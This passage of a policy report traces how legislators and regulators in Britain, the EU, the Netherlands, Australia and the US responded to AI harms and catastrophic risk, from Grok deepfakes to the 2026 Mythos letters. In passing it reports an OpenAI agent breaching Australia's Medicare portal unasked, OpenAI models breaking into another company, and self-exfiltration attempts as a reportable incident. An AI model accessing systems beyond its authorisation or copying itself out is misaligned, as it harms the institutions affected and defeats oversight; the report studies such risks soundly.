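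Ofcom has moved more slowly since. In February and March its researchers used their own accounts and devices to check what X and Grok did, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). During the investigation they found that some accounts X had not verified as adult could see pornography. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to Grok. On 14 October Ofcom dropped, for the time being, the part of the case about protecting children from harmful material and kept the part about illegal content. Nine months after the investigation started, Ofcom had reached no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) also warned the wider technology industry that companies had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

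Some British legislators were pressing for action on catastrophic risk in the same period, with less success. In July 2024 the new Labour government had said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. By December 2025 more than a hundred MPs and peers had backed a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding rules on such systems. The government had not introduced a bill when the Grok scandal began, and the scandal then took up ministers' time. A ban on nudification tools was also an easier case to make in the Commons, because victims could speak for it and almost no one opposed it.

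### European legislators and the code of practice

The argument over priorities was more explicit in the EU, because officials had to write a list of risks. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these broadly, as risks that arise from the models' most advanced capabilities and could have large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies that follow it an accepted way to show that they comply with the law.

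The Commission asked independent experts to draft the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had warned American senators in 2023 about losing control of AI. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks companies should deal with. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could consider.

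Later that month several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, also signed the letter. They argued that a code of practice must not narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed, and called doing so "dangerous" and "undemocratic". They wanted companies to be required to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy as well.

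They had a good legal argument, since the act's definition mentions fundamental rights. The drafters' choice was also defensible, because the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. Other parts of the act regulate AI in hiring and lending at the point of use, where somebody can measure who gets rejected. A company testing a general-purpose model before release cannot know which employers will use it or how.

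The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, went partway towards the legislators' position. Companies that sign its safety chapter must follow a process to identify systemic risks beyond the four it names, and must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they do. The four named risks remained the only ones that every signatory must assess in every case. A company can follow the process, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, and assess that risk no further.

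The letter came before that change, but civil society groups had made similar complaints about the third draft, and the drafters revised every version after hundreds of comments. The members of Parliament may have had extra influence because they knew what the negotiators had meant, but they did not reverse the order of priorities.

In this case the legislators wanted more attention to a present harm, but officials and experts gave priority to catastrophic risks. The legislators had made that possible by putting a duty about systemic risk into the act, which gave a regulator a reason to work on dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. The FTC and the EEOC have no comparable duty.

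### The European ban on nudification apps

When Grok's images reached Europe, members of the European Parliament could seek a change in the law instead of relying on a letter. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act meant mainly to delay and simplify some of its duties. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification, but Parliament and the member states' governments both supported adding one in the negotiations that followed. The Commission also opened an investigation of X under existing law on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom did.

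The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legislature acted after the scandal but before the Commission, whose proposal had left the subject out. The rule took effect less than a year after the first reports, which is quick for the EU.

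The same amendments delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit and access to public benefits. The duties were due to start in August 2026. Most will now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. Companies and several governments had asked for the delay because the technical standards were not ready. Applicants rejected by such software seldom know it, so they are unlikely to complain about the delay.

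### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch legislators forced a government out of office over a scandal in which software played a part. From about 2013, the tax authority used a program to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined high-scoring applications by hand, without telling parents why. Over the years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes in their paperwork.

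The Dutch parliament had helped create the problem. In 2013 a television report showed that criminal gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim Dutch benefits, and members of parliament angrily demanded tougher action. The tax authority set up a team that year to pursue organised fraud, and the team treated whole groups of parents as suspects. Pressure from parliament quickly moved the agency towards a visible harm, fraud against the taxpayer, and away from a less visible one, the mistreatment of innocent claimants.

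Members of parliament later helped expose the damage. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Two members, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, questioned ministers for years, using material from a lawyer for some of the parents and from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL. In November 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath, and on 17 December it published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee blamed ministers, the tax authority and judges, as well as legislators, who had passed a law that left little room for leniency. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

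The report was mostly about harsh rules and officials who withheld information. The data protection authority and Amnesty International gave the software more attention. The data protection authority had found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful, and Amnesty published a study of the scoring program in 2021. In December 2021 the parties forming the next government promised a regulator to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. In January 2023 the data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate that work across Dutch regulators, with a budget of €1 million in its first year, due to reach €3.6 million by 2026.

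The coalition agreement would probably not have included this promise without the inquiry, so Parliament led here, unlike the senators who wrote to the EEOC. It helped that the inquiry had brought down a government. The government kept the promise, but the effect was limited. The unit coordinates other regulators and reports on risks, but it gained no new power to punish anyone. The data protection authority had also started its own investigation of the tax authority long before the hearings, and the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, would have required some national supervision of AI anyway.

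After a lawyer and reporters found out why the parents had been treated as they were, the parents could tell a committee what had happened to them. Their testimony made discrimination by a public body a higher priority. The new government did not include catastrophic risk in what it asked the regulator to check.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November Australia was planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

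Australian senators question officials about their departments at "estimates" hearings several times a year, and can press hard because the government seldom has a majority in the Senate. But for three months they could not ask about the breach, because even the ministers responsible for Medicare did not know about it. Members of Congress who wrote to American companies after other incidents with AI agents also depended on somebody disclosing those incidents.

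In November 2024 a Senate select committee on AI had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses and asked the government to count general-purpose models, the kind that run such agents, as high-risk. The committee was more concerned with workers, artists and biased decisions than with software breaking into government systems. In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws instead, and promised an AI safety institute to advise regulators.

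The breach changed the politics of that choice more than the committee had. It involved a public service that nearly every Australian uses, a foreign company and a long delay before disclosure. It also falls between near-term harm and catastrophic risk, because it did little damage but the agent entered a system that nobody had asked it to enter. A new law on unauthorised agents would address both kinds of risk. A law written only to protect health records or punish late disclosure would address what went wrong in June, but not the more capable systems that worry researchers.

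## Congress and the US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit, the British and American governments each announced a public body to test frontier models. In both countries the executive acted without waiting for a law. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October telling NIST, the standards agency, to write guidance on testing models for cyber and biological dangers. Days later his administration announced that NIST would run a US AI Safety Institute (AISI).

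The US AI Safety Institute's main work was testing advanced models, whereas other American agencies handle AI alongside subjects such as job discrimination, car safety or telephone calls. Its dealings with Congress are therefore unusually direct evidence of how pressure from legislators affects work on catastrophic risk.

### An institute that could only ask

Like the rest of NIST, the institute could not order a company to do anything, so it had to ask developers for access to their models. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release. If a test had suggested that a model could help someone build a weapon, the institute could have warned the company and other parts of the government, but it could not have delayed the release.

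Congress had not created the institute, so a later president could easily close it or change its work. The institute also had no budget, because the administration had sent Congress its fiscal 2024 spending request in March 2023, eight months before the institute existed. It therefore needed supporters in Congress from the start.

### The House Science Committee's letter

The first serious attention the institute got from Congress was critical. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the signers as the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders from both parties of two subcommittees. NIST could not treat this as a letter from the minority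 party, because Lucas could call its officials to a hearing.

One complaint was about how the institute would choose the outside researchers it paid. In a Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Lucas's spokesperson said that on 2 November NIST staff had told committee staff of plans to fund two outside groups without a competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plans at a public session on the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

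The members also criticised the research itself, writing that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not faced expert criticism, and that people in the field disagreed about basic definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported their worry that public money might pay for invalid tests or for work that companies kept secret. They warned that good tests of whether a model is trustworthy could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would award grants and use its funds, and said they expected its grant recipients to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

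The letter did not name the two groups, but Politico's sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, said one was RAND, a think tank that has long done research for the government. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy is linked to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritize catastrophic risks. RAND staff had also helped write Biden's order. Both sources said the committee was uneasy about RAND's growing attention to threats to humanity's survival and its ties to Open Philanthropy.

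The committee already knew RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had testified at its AI hearing in June 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who testified at the same hearing, told Politico in December that the letter showed Congress was beginning to understand how much measurement matters.

### What NIST did in reply

In response, a NIST spokesperson told reporters that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. The spokesperson would not say whether staff had told the committee about RAND on 2 November. NIST does not seem to have published a reply to the letter or announced an award to RAND for the institute. In September 2024 it gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a research centre on testing AI.

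If Lucas's spokesperson described the November meeting correctly, NIST went within six weeks from planning awards without a competition to considering a competition, most likely because of the letter. Politico was also asking questions by then, but they were about the letter.

The letter had less visible effect on what the institute studied. In April 2024 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, appointed Paul Christiano to lead the institute's safety work. He is a researcher best known for studying how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and for openly discussing the chance of disaster. The department probably would not have chosen him if it had been trying to calm a committee alarmed by existential risk.

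### Rigour, or suspicion of catastrophic risk

The letter appears to defend ordinary scientific practice. Agencies normally hold competitions for research grants, and a new institute with few staff would have relied heavily on whichever groups it chose. In February 2024, Lofgren and two other signers, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). They therefore probably did not want to deprive the institute of resources.

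People who worry about catastrophic risk could still read the letter as a warning. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of research without academic peer review, and the technology company's policy specialist complained to Politico that people who study existential risk use no benchmarks. Whatever its motive, a demand for established measurements puts this work at a disadvantage, because nobody can count how often AI causes a pandemic the way a researcher can count how often hiring software rejects qualified women. The best available substitute is to test whether a model gives a would-be attacker real help. The methods for doing so barely existed in 2023, and developing them was one of the institute's purposes.

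RAND's work shows that the members' caution was reasonable. The report they criticised described an unfinished experiment. The results, published in January 2024, showed that teams planning a mock biological attack with a chatbot's help did not do significantly better than teams using only the internet. Peer review might have delayed the first report, but the finished experiment was the sort of measurement the committee said it wanted.

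On balance, a wish to defend rigour explains the letter better than hostility to concerns about catastrophic risk. The evidence for that hostility comes from two unnamed people, one of whom worked for a company the institute might test.

A later letter about RAND was hostile. On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave Matheny two weeks to produce documents about RAND's part in Biden's order. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he accused the administration of using undefined "harms" as an excuse to censor speech and favour established AI companies, and called NIST's safety standards "woke". He objected more to concern about disinformation than to concern about biological weapons, but the order covered both and he did not separate them.

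He also pointed out that Biden's order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Politico reported that RAND staff had also given the White House written drafts, so Alstott's ideas could have reached it without the hearing, even though the timing makes this look like a rare case of testimony about catastrophic risk becoming policy within weeks.

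### Ten million dollars a year

On 5 January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked appropriators for $10 million for NIST. According to their letter (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), NIST would use the money to hire specialists in red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), set up a joint research centre, and support a consortium of companies and other groups. The senators called this their "understanding", so officials had presumably told them. In effect, NIST got its request to Congress after missing the normal budget round.

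The explanatory statement for the 2024 spending law, passed in March, let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, took credit for the money in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* and called it a down payment. None of the money was new. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the agency's acting head of programme coordination, shows that Congress cut funding for NIST's own research from $890 million to $857 million, and that the institute's share had to come out of the smaller sum. In the same account, Congress increased funding for projects that members had chosen for outside groups from $62.5 million to about $223 million.

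| Fiscal year | Request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ten members of Congress asked for $10 million for the institute | Up to $10 million, taken from existing research money |
| 2025 | NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI, including the institute | No increase; the $10 million ceiling stayed |
| 2026 | President Trump proposed $832 million for all of NIST, down from $1,157 million | $1.85 billion for NIST, with at least $55 million for its AI work and up to $10 million for the renamed centre |

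The 2025 request failed because Congress funded that year through a continuing resolution. Szakal (2025) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to recently hired staff. That month, a coalition again asked House appropriators for the $47.7 million in a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). Testing was one of the few things that groups worried about very different harms could ask for together. The coalition included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights discrimination, and Anthropic.

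Congress rejected Trump's cut for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed $6 million for the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* gives the final terms, which the House approved by 397 votes to 28 in January 2026. That April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter urging appropriators to prioritise NIST in the next year's bill.

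In three budgets, Congress never allowed the institute more than four senators had requested as initial funding. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* pointed out that Britain's institute began with £100 million, more than ten times as much. The think tank argued that the difference showed in hiring, because Britain had already recruited several leading researchers. Still, Congress preserved the US institute's funding when the president wanted to cut its agency by more than a quarter, an outcome most programmes would have been content with.

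### The Senate framework on extreme risks

On 16 April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King released the most detailed proposal in Congress for addressing catastrophic AI risk. Their letter and framework cover AI that helps someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The senators acknowledged other problems, such as fraud and bias, but left them out so that the plan would complement bills on those subjects without competing with them.

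The framework would have covered only future models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold borrowed from Biden's order. A model above that line would count if it was general-purpose or meant for work in fields such as bioengineering or cybersecurity. The rules would then have applied at three points:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they were, especially foreign ones.
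- Developers would notify an overseer before training a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, the overseer would evaluate the model and issue a licence. A low-risk model might be free for anyone to download, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

Congress could choose the overseer. The senators suggested a committee drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

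No agency took up the framework, and none could have done so in full, because a regulator cannot require a licence unless a law allows it. The senators had addressed it to Schumer and three colleagues, who were preparing a plan for AI legislation. The road map that Schumer's group published in May mentioned existential risk once, in a remark about what some participants at a briefing believed. In June, Romney said that no one in the United States had taken any regulatory action against such dangers, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The Commerce Department later proposed making developers report safety tests, but that proposal came from Biden's order, which was six months older than the framework. There is no sign that the executive branch took any ideas from the senators, who had drawn on its earlier work.

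Part of the letter's evidence was thin. To support the claim that AI could assist a biological attack, it cited RAND's 2023 report, apparently the one the House members had criticised, rather than the less alarming results published in January. The letter also offered a good deal of other evidence, including warnings from the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the British government.

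Critics wanted changes in opposite directions. IBM opposed licensing and told reporters that courts should hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI might escape human control, thought the plan too narrow because all four of the dangers the senators listed involved somebody misusing AI. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that a highly capable system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well.

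In December 2024 the group, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a softer bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards and would presume that it should approve the release, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. Developers who broke the rules would face penalties. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

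The institute came closer to getting its own law in 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a centre for evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Congress did not enact the bill.

### China and a new name

After Trump revoked Biden's order, the institute's future looked doubtful. Its director left in February 2025. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside partners, removing references to AI safety and fairness and asking them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

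Members of Congress who worried about China supported the institute. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones. On 23 May the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to give the institute a larger role. They wanted it to assess the dangers and weaknesses of the best Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent the theft of their technology, and prepare for changes in the competition between the two countries. They also wanted to discuss what resources the institute would need (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025).

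Eleven days later, on 3 June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would look for demonstrable risks, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and it would examine foreign models for back doors and hostile influence. He also told it to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

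Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi got much of what they wanted, but they probably did not cause the change. They had praised the institute under its old name and had not asked for a new one. Officials had started to reshape the work by March, as the revised agreement described by *Wired* shows, and a department seldom rewrites an agency's mission in eleven days. Lutnick presented the change as part of the president's policy. When the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, it cited the White House's July AI plan, which called for such studies. The letter may have helped indirectly, by showing Lutnick that closing the institute would annoy Republicans who wanted to know what Chinese models could do.

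### What national security kept, and what it left out

Once supporters described testing as a matter of national security, support for it no longer depended on people's opinion of "AI safety", a term that many Republicans had come to associate with censorship. Congress's strongest instruction on testing came in July 2025, the month after the renaming. *Senate Report 119-44*, from the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee, directed NIST to give priority to testing AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm". It also encouraged NIST to prepare to test the most capable models before their release, and directed it to publish regular assessments of foreign models.

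The same passage addresses several near-term harms in weaker terms. The committee encouraged NIST to study fraud and scams and to include a wider mix of people in its tests of facial recognition, but did not mention hiring software. This report was unusual in ordering work on catastrophic risk while only encouraging work on visible harms. But the committee set aside only $6 million for the centre, which could not pay for much work, even where the instruction was firm.

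The new framing also narrowed the risks. The Senate framework, the China committee's letter and Lutnick's list all focus on hostile states or terrorists, and none directly addresses an AI system that acts against the wishes of the American company running it. MIRI had raised this gap in 2024. The appropriators' phrase about catastrophic harm is broad enough to include this risk, and some tests for cyber skills would also help in studying it, but no legislator in these letters asked the centre to study loss of control.

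Work on fairness lost more. NIST had published guidance on AI bias in 2022, and the fair housing campaigners who signed the May 2025 letter were still relying on NIST's tests. A centre focused on weapons and foreign rivals has little reason to measure whether an American bank's model turns down Black borrowers.

The institute gained no new power, and Lutnick's centre could still see an American model before release only if its developer agreed. American companies lose nothing when a flaw is found in a Chinese model, and may gain customers, but a finding against an American model could cost its developer months of sales. The centre still had no law of its own in 2026, when FedScoop reported on a bipartisan bill to provide one. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, had signed the critical letter of December 2023.

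## Letters and hearings on frontier models in 2026

Until 2026, members of Congress who warned about frontier models had to rely mostly on predictions and on experiments such as RAND's mock biological attack. They gained a more definite example on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including in every major operating system and web browser. Over the next six months, members of both parties wrote to the administration and to AI companies, and the administration issued an executive order, restricted two models and set up a task force.

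| Date in 2026 | Administration and companies | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos; financial officials warn banks | |
| 4–6 May | Reports, then an official, describe plans to vet new models | |
| 13 May | | 35 House members and Senator Jim Banks write separately to the administration |
| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order | |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | |
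| 9–12 June | Press reports new limits on the testing centre; the Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | |
| 26 June | The department partly lifts the restrictions | Senator Ted Budd writes about the testing centre |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company | |
| August | | Five Democratic senators, then Representative Ro Khanna, write to the administration |
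| 10 September | | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen write separately to OpenAI |
| 24–30 September | AI executives sign an accord at the White House (29th) | Senator Todd Young writes (24th); Hawley holds a hearing (30th) |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force | |
| 6–13 October | | Two Democratic senators write, then Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds |
| 15 October | The task force holds its first official meeting | |

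### Mythos and the May letters

Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model.

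By the end of April the White House was discussing how to test new models before release. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) says officials had described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that week. The White House was also considering having the Pentagon test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with that plan said it was "fairly far along", and one said work on it had begun before Mythos. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security,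 Hassett Says* (2026).

The two letters came a week later, on 13 May. Nineteen Republicans and sixteen Democrats from the House wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. They were most worried about the number of flaws that needed fixing, according to the text published by Rep. Latta's office (2026). Anthropic had reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos found were still unpatched, and the members doubted that software makers could check and repair them fast enough. They asked Cairncross to plan for a large number of flaw reports and to set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to give trusted defenders early access to their models.

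They also wanted a process for noticing when a model became able to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to speed up AI research, and they wanted Congress to be told promptly. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials, including Bessent and Cairncross. He opened the letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), by praising how they were managing the threat from Mythos. He then wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control. He asked what the government would need to assess loss of control and AI that can do AI research. He also asked whether companies should be "expected or mandated" to report certain incidents, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a company's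 systems, and what would happen if a company stopped sharing information voluntarily.

The four senators' framework of 2024 and the China committee's letter of 2025 had not addressed loss of control. Banks raised it while arguing that America had to beat China to AI that outperforms people at AI research, which he thought might be the most important threshold. He saw the two concerns as connected because the country that wins the race still has to control what it has built.

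### An order cancelled, then signed

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry feared voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

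The president signed an executive order twelve days later, without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text is nearly identical to the draft Politico published in May.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the review in stages. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, write a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order also required the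 Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also added the commerce secretary, whose department houses the AI testing centre at NIST, to the list of officials to consult.

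### What the May letters changed

The members wrote before the order was issued, but White House staff had already been working on model reviews for at least two weeks, and perhaps since before Mythos. The order does not mention any letter. Banks was partly congratulating officials on work in progress, and the House members asked Cairncross to avoid duplicating effective work that others had already begun.

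The order can't be compared with similar orders that nobody pressed for, but it can be compared with the letters. Their signers asked for some things that officials were already considering and others that officials had not mentioned. If the letters had steered the administration, some of the requests officials had not mentioned should appear in the order, but few do. The order covers software flaws and early access for defenders. It does not provide for tests of a model's usefulness in making weapons, its ability to do AI research or its tendency to escape control, and it does not require companies to report incidents or officials to brief Congress. Even on software flaws, the House members wanted CISA to lead, but Trump gave the job to the Treasury.

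The consultation with the commerce secretary is a possible exception, since the House members had asked that his department help evaluate models. But the change is small, and he could have asked for it himself.

A few phone calls seem to have had more effect than a letter from 35 members of Congress. The calls delayed the order, and the shorter review is closest to what the industry wanted, though other lobbying may explain that change. Trump did not make testing mandatory, although Steve Bannon and more than sixty other Trump supporters had urged him to in a letter days before the cancelled ceremony, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

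The letters may still have helped officials who wanted the order signed, such as Bessent, argue that Republicans in Congress would not object, though there is no public evidence that anyone used them this way. Democrats who supported the policy gave the administration little credit for it. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that officials were redoing Biden's policy, which they had "hastily dismantled".

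### New limits on the testing centre

Despite its modest budget, the NIST centre began 2026 in a relatively strong position, having signed new agreements with leading companies to test their models before release. But in April the administration removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

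On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had reined in the centre. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Sen. Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's new role and asked that the centre keep working alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly on commercial grounds, writing that American developers and researchers learn from the centre's published tests and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models.

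Some publishing continued. In July NIST posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the centre had tested with Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Budd had asked for this sort of work, but his letter probably had little influence. The White House had already ordered studies of Chinese models in its July 2025 AI plan, and a joint test with a foreign government would have been awkward to suppress. Publishing a Chinese model's faults is also easier because it embarrasses no American company.

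On 13 August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own 2025 plan had told it to study. Khanna (2026) also asked why the centre's heads had been removed, why documents about its agreements with companies had been taken down, and why its reports had been blocked. He set a deadline of 1 September but, like most minority letters, his did not threaten any consequences.

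### Senators ask how the government judges a model

While the White House promoted a voluntary review, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its newest model after talks with the administration.

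The department issued its sudden order without publishing any criteria, although the House members had asked a month earlier for clear and consistent criteria for expanding or limiting access to models. This is stronger evidence against the letter's influence than what the executive order left out, because officials were dealing with the problem the members had described.

On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked six officials to explain the policy. Their letter, published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), contains nine questions and asks for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The senators wanted to know:

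- what standards the government uses to decide that a model is dangerous, and which agencies decide;
- what legal powers it relies on, including when it asks a company informally to change a model;
- how a company can challenge a decision;
- how officials tell a single successful attempt to get round a model's safeguards from a danger serious enough to justify restrictions.

These questions concern both safety and business. The senators supported action against misuse and "misalignment in the models themselves", meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But they devoted more of the letter to predictability. They argued that customers who cannot be sure of keeping an American model may choose a Chinese one, and noted that one Chinese lab's shares had roughly doubled after the June order. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026),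 from Sen. Warner's office, also stresses the unpredictability. The senators wanted Congress to write a permanent framework into law.

Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, so it was due on 1 August, two days before the senators wrote. The agencies had still not released it in early October. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators then asked how far the industry had influenced it. Senators may have learned more in a private staff briefing, which would leave no public record. But companies and the public still could not see the standards that the August letter had asked about first.

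### The breach at Hugging Face

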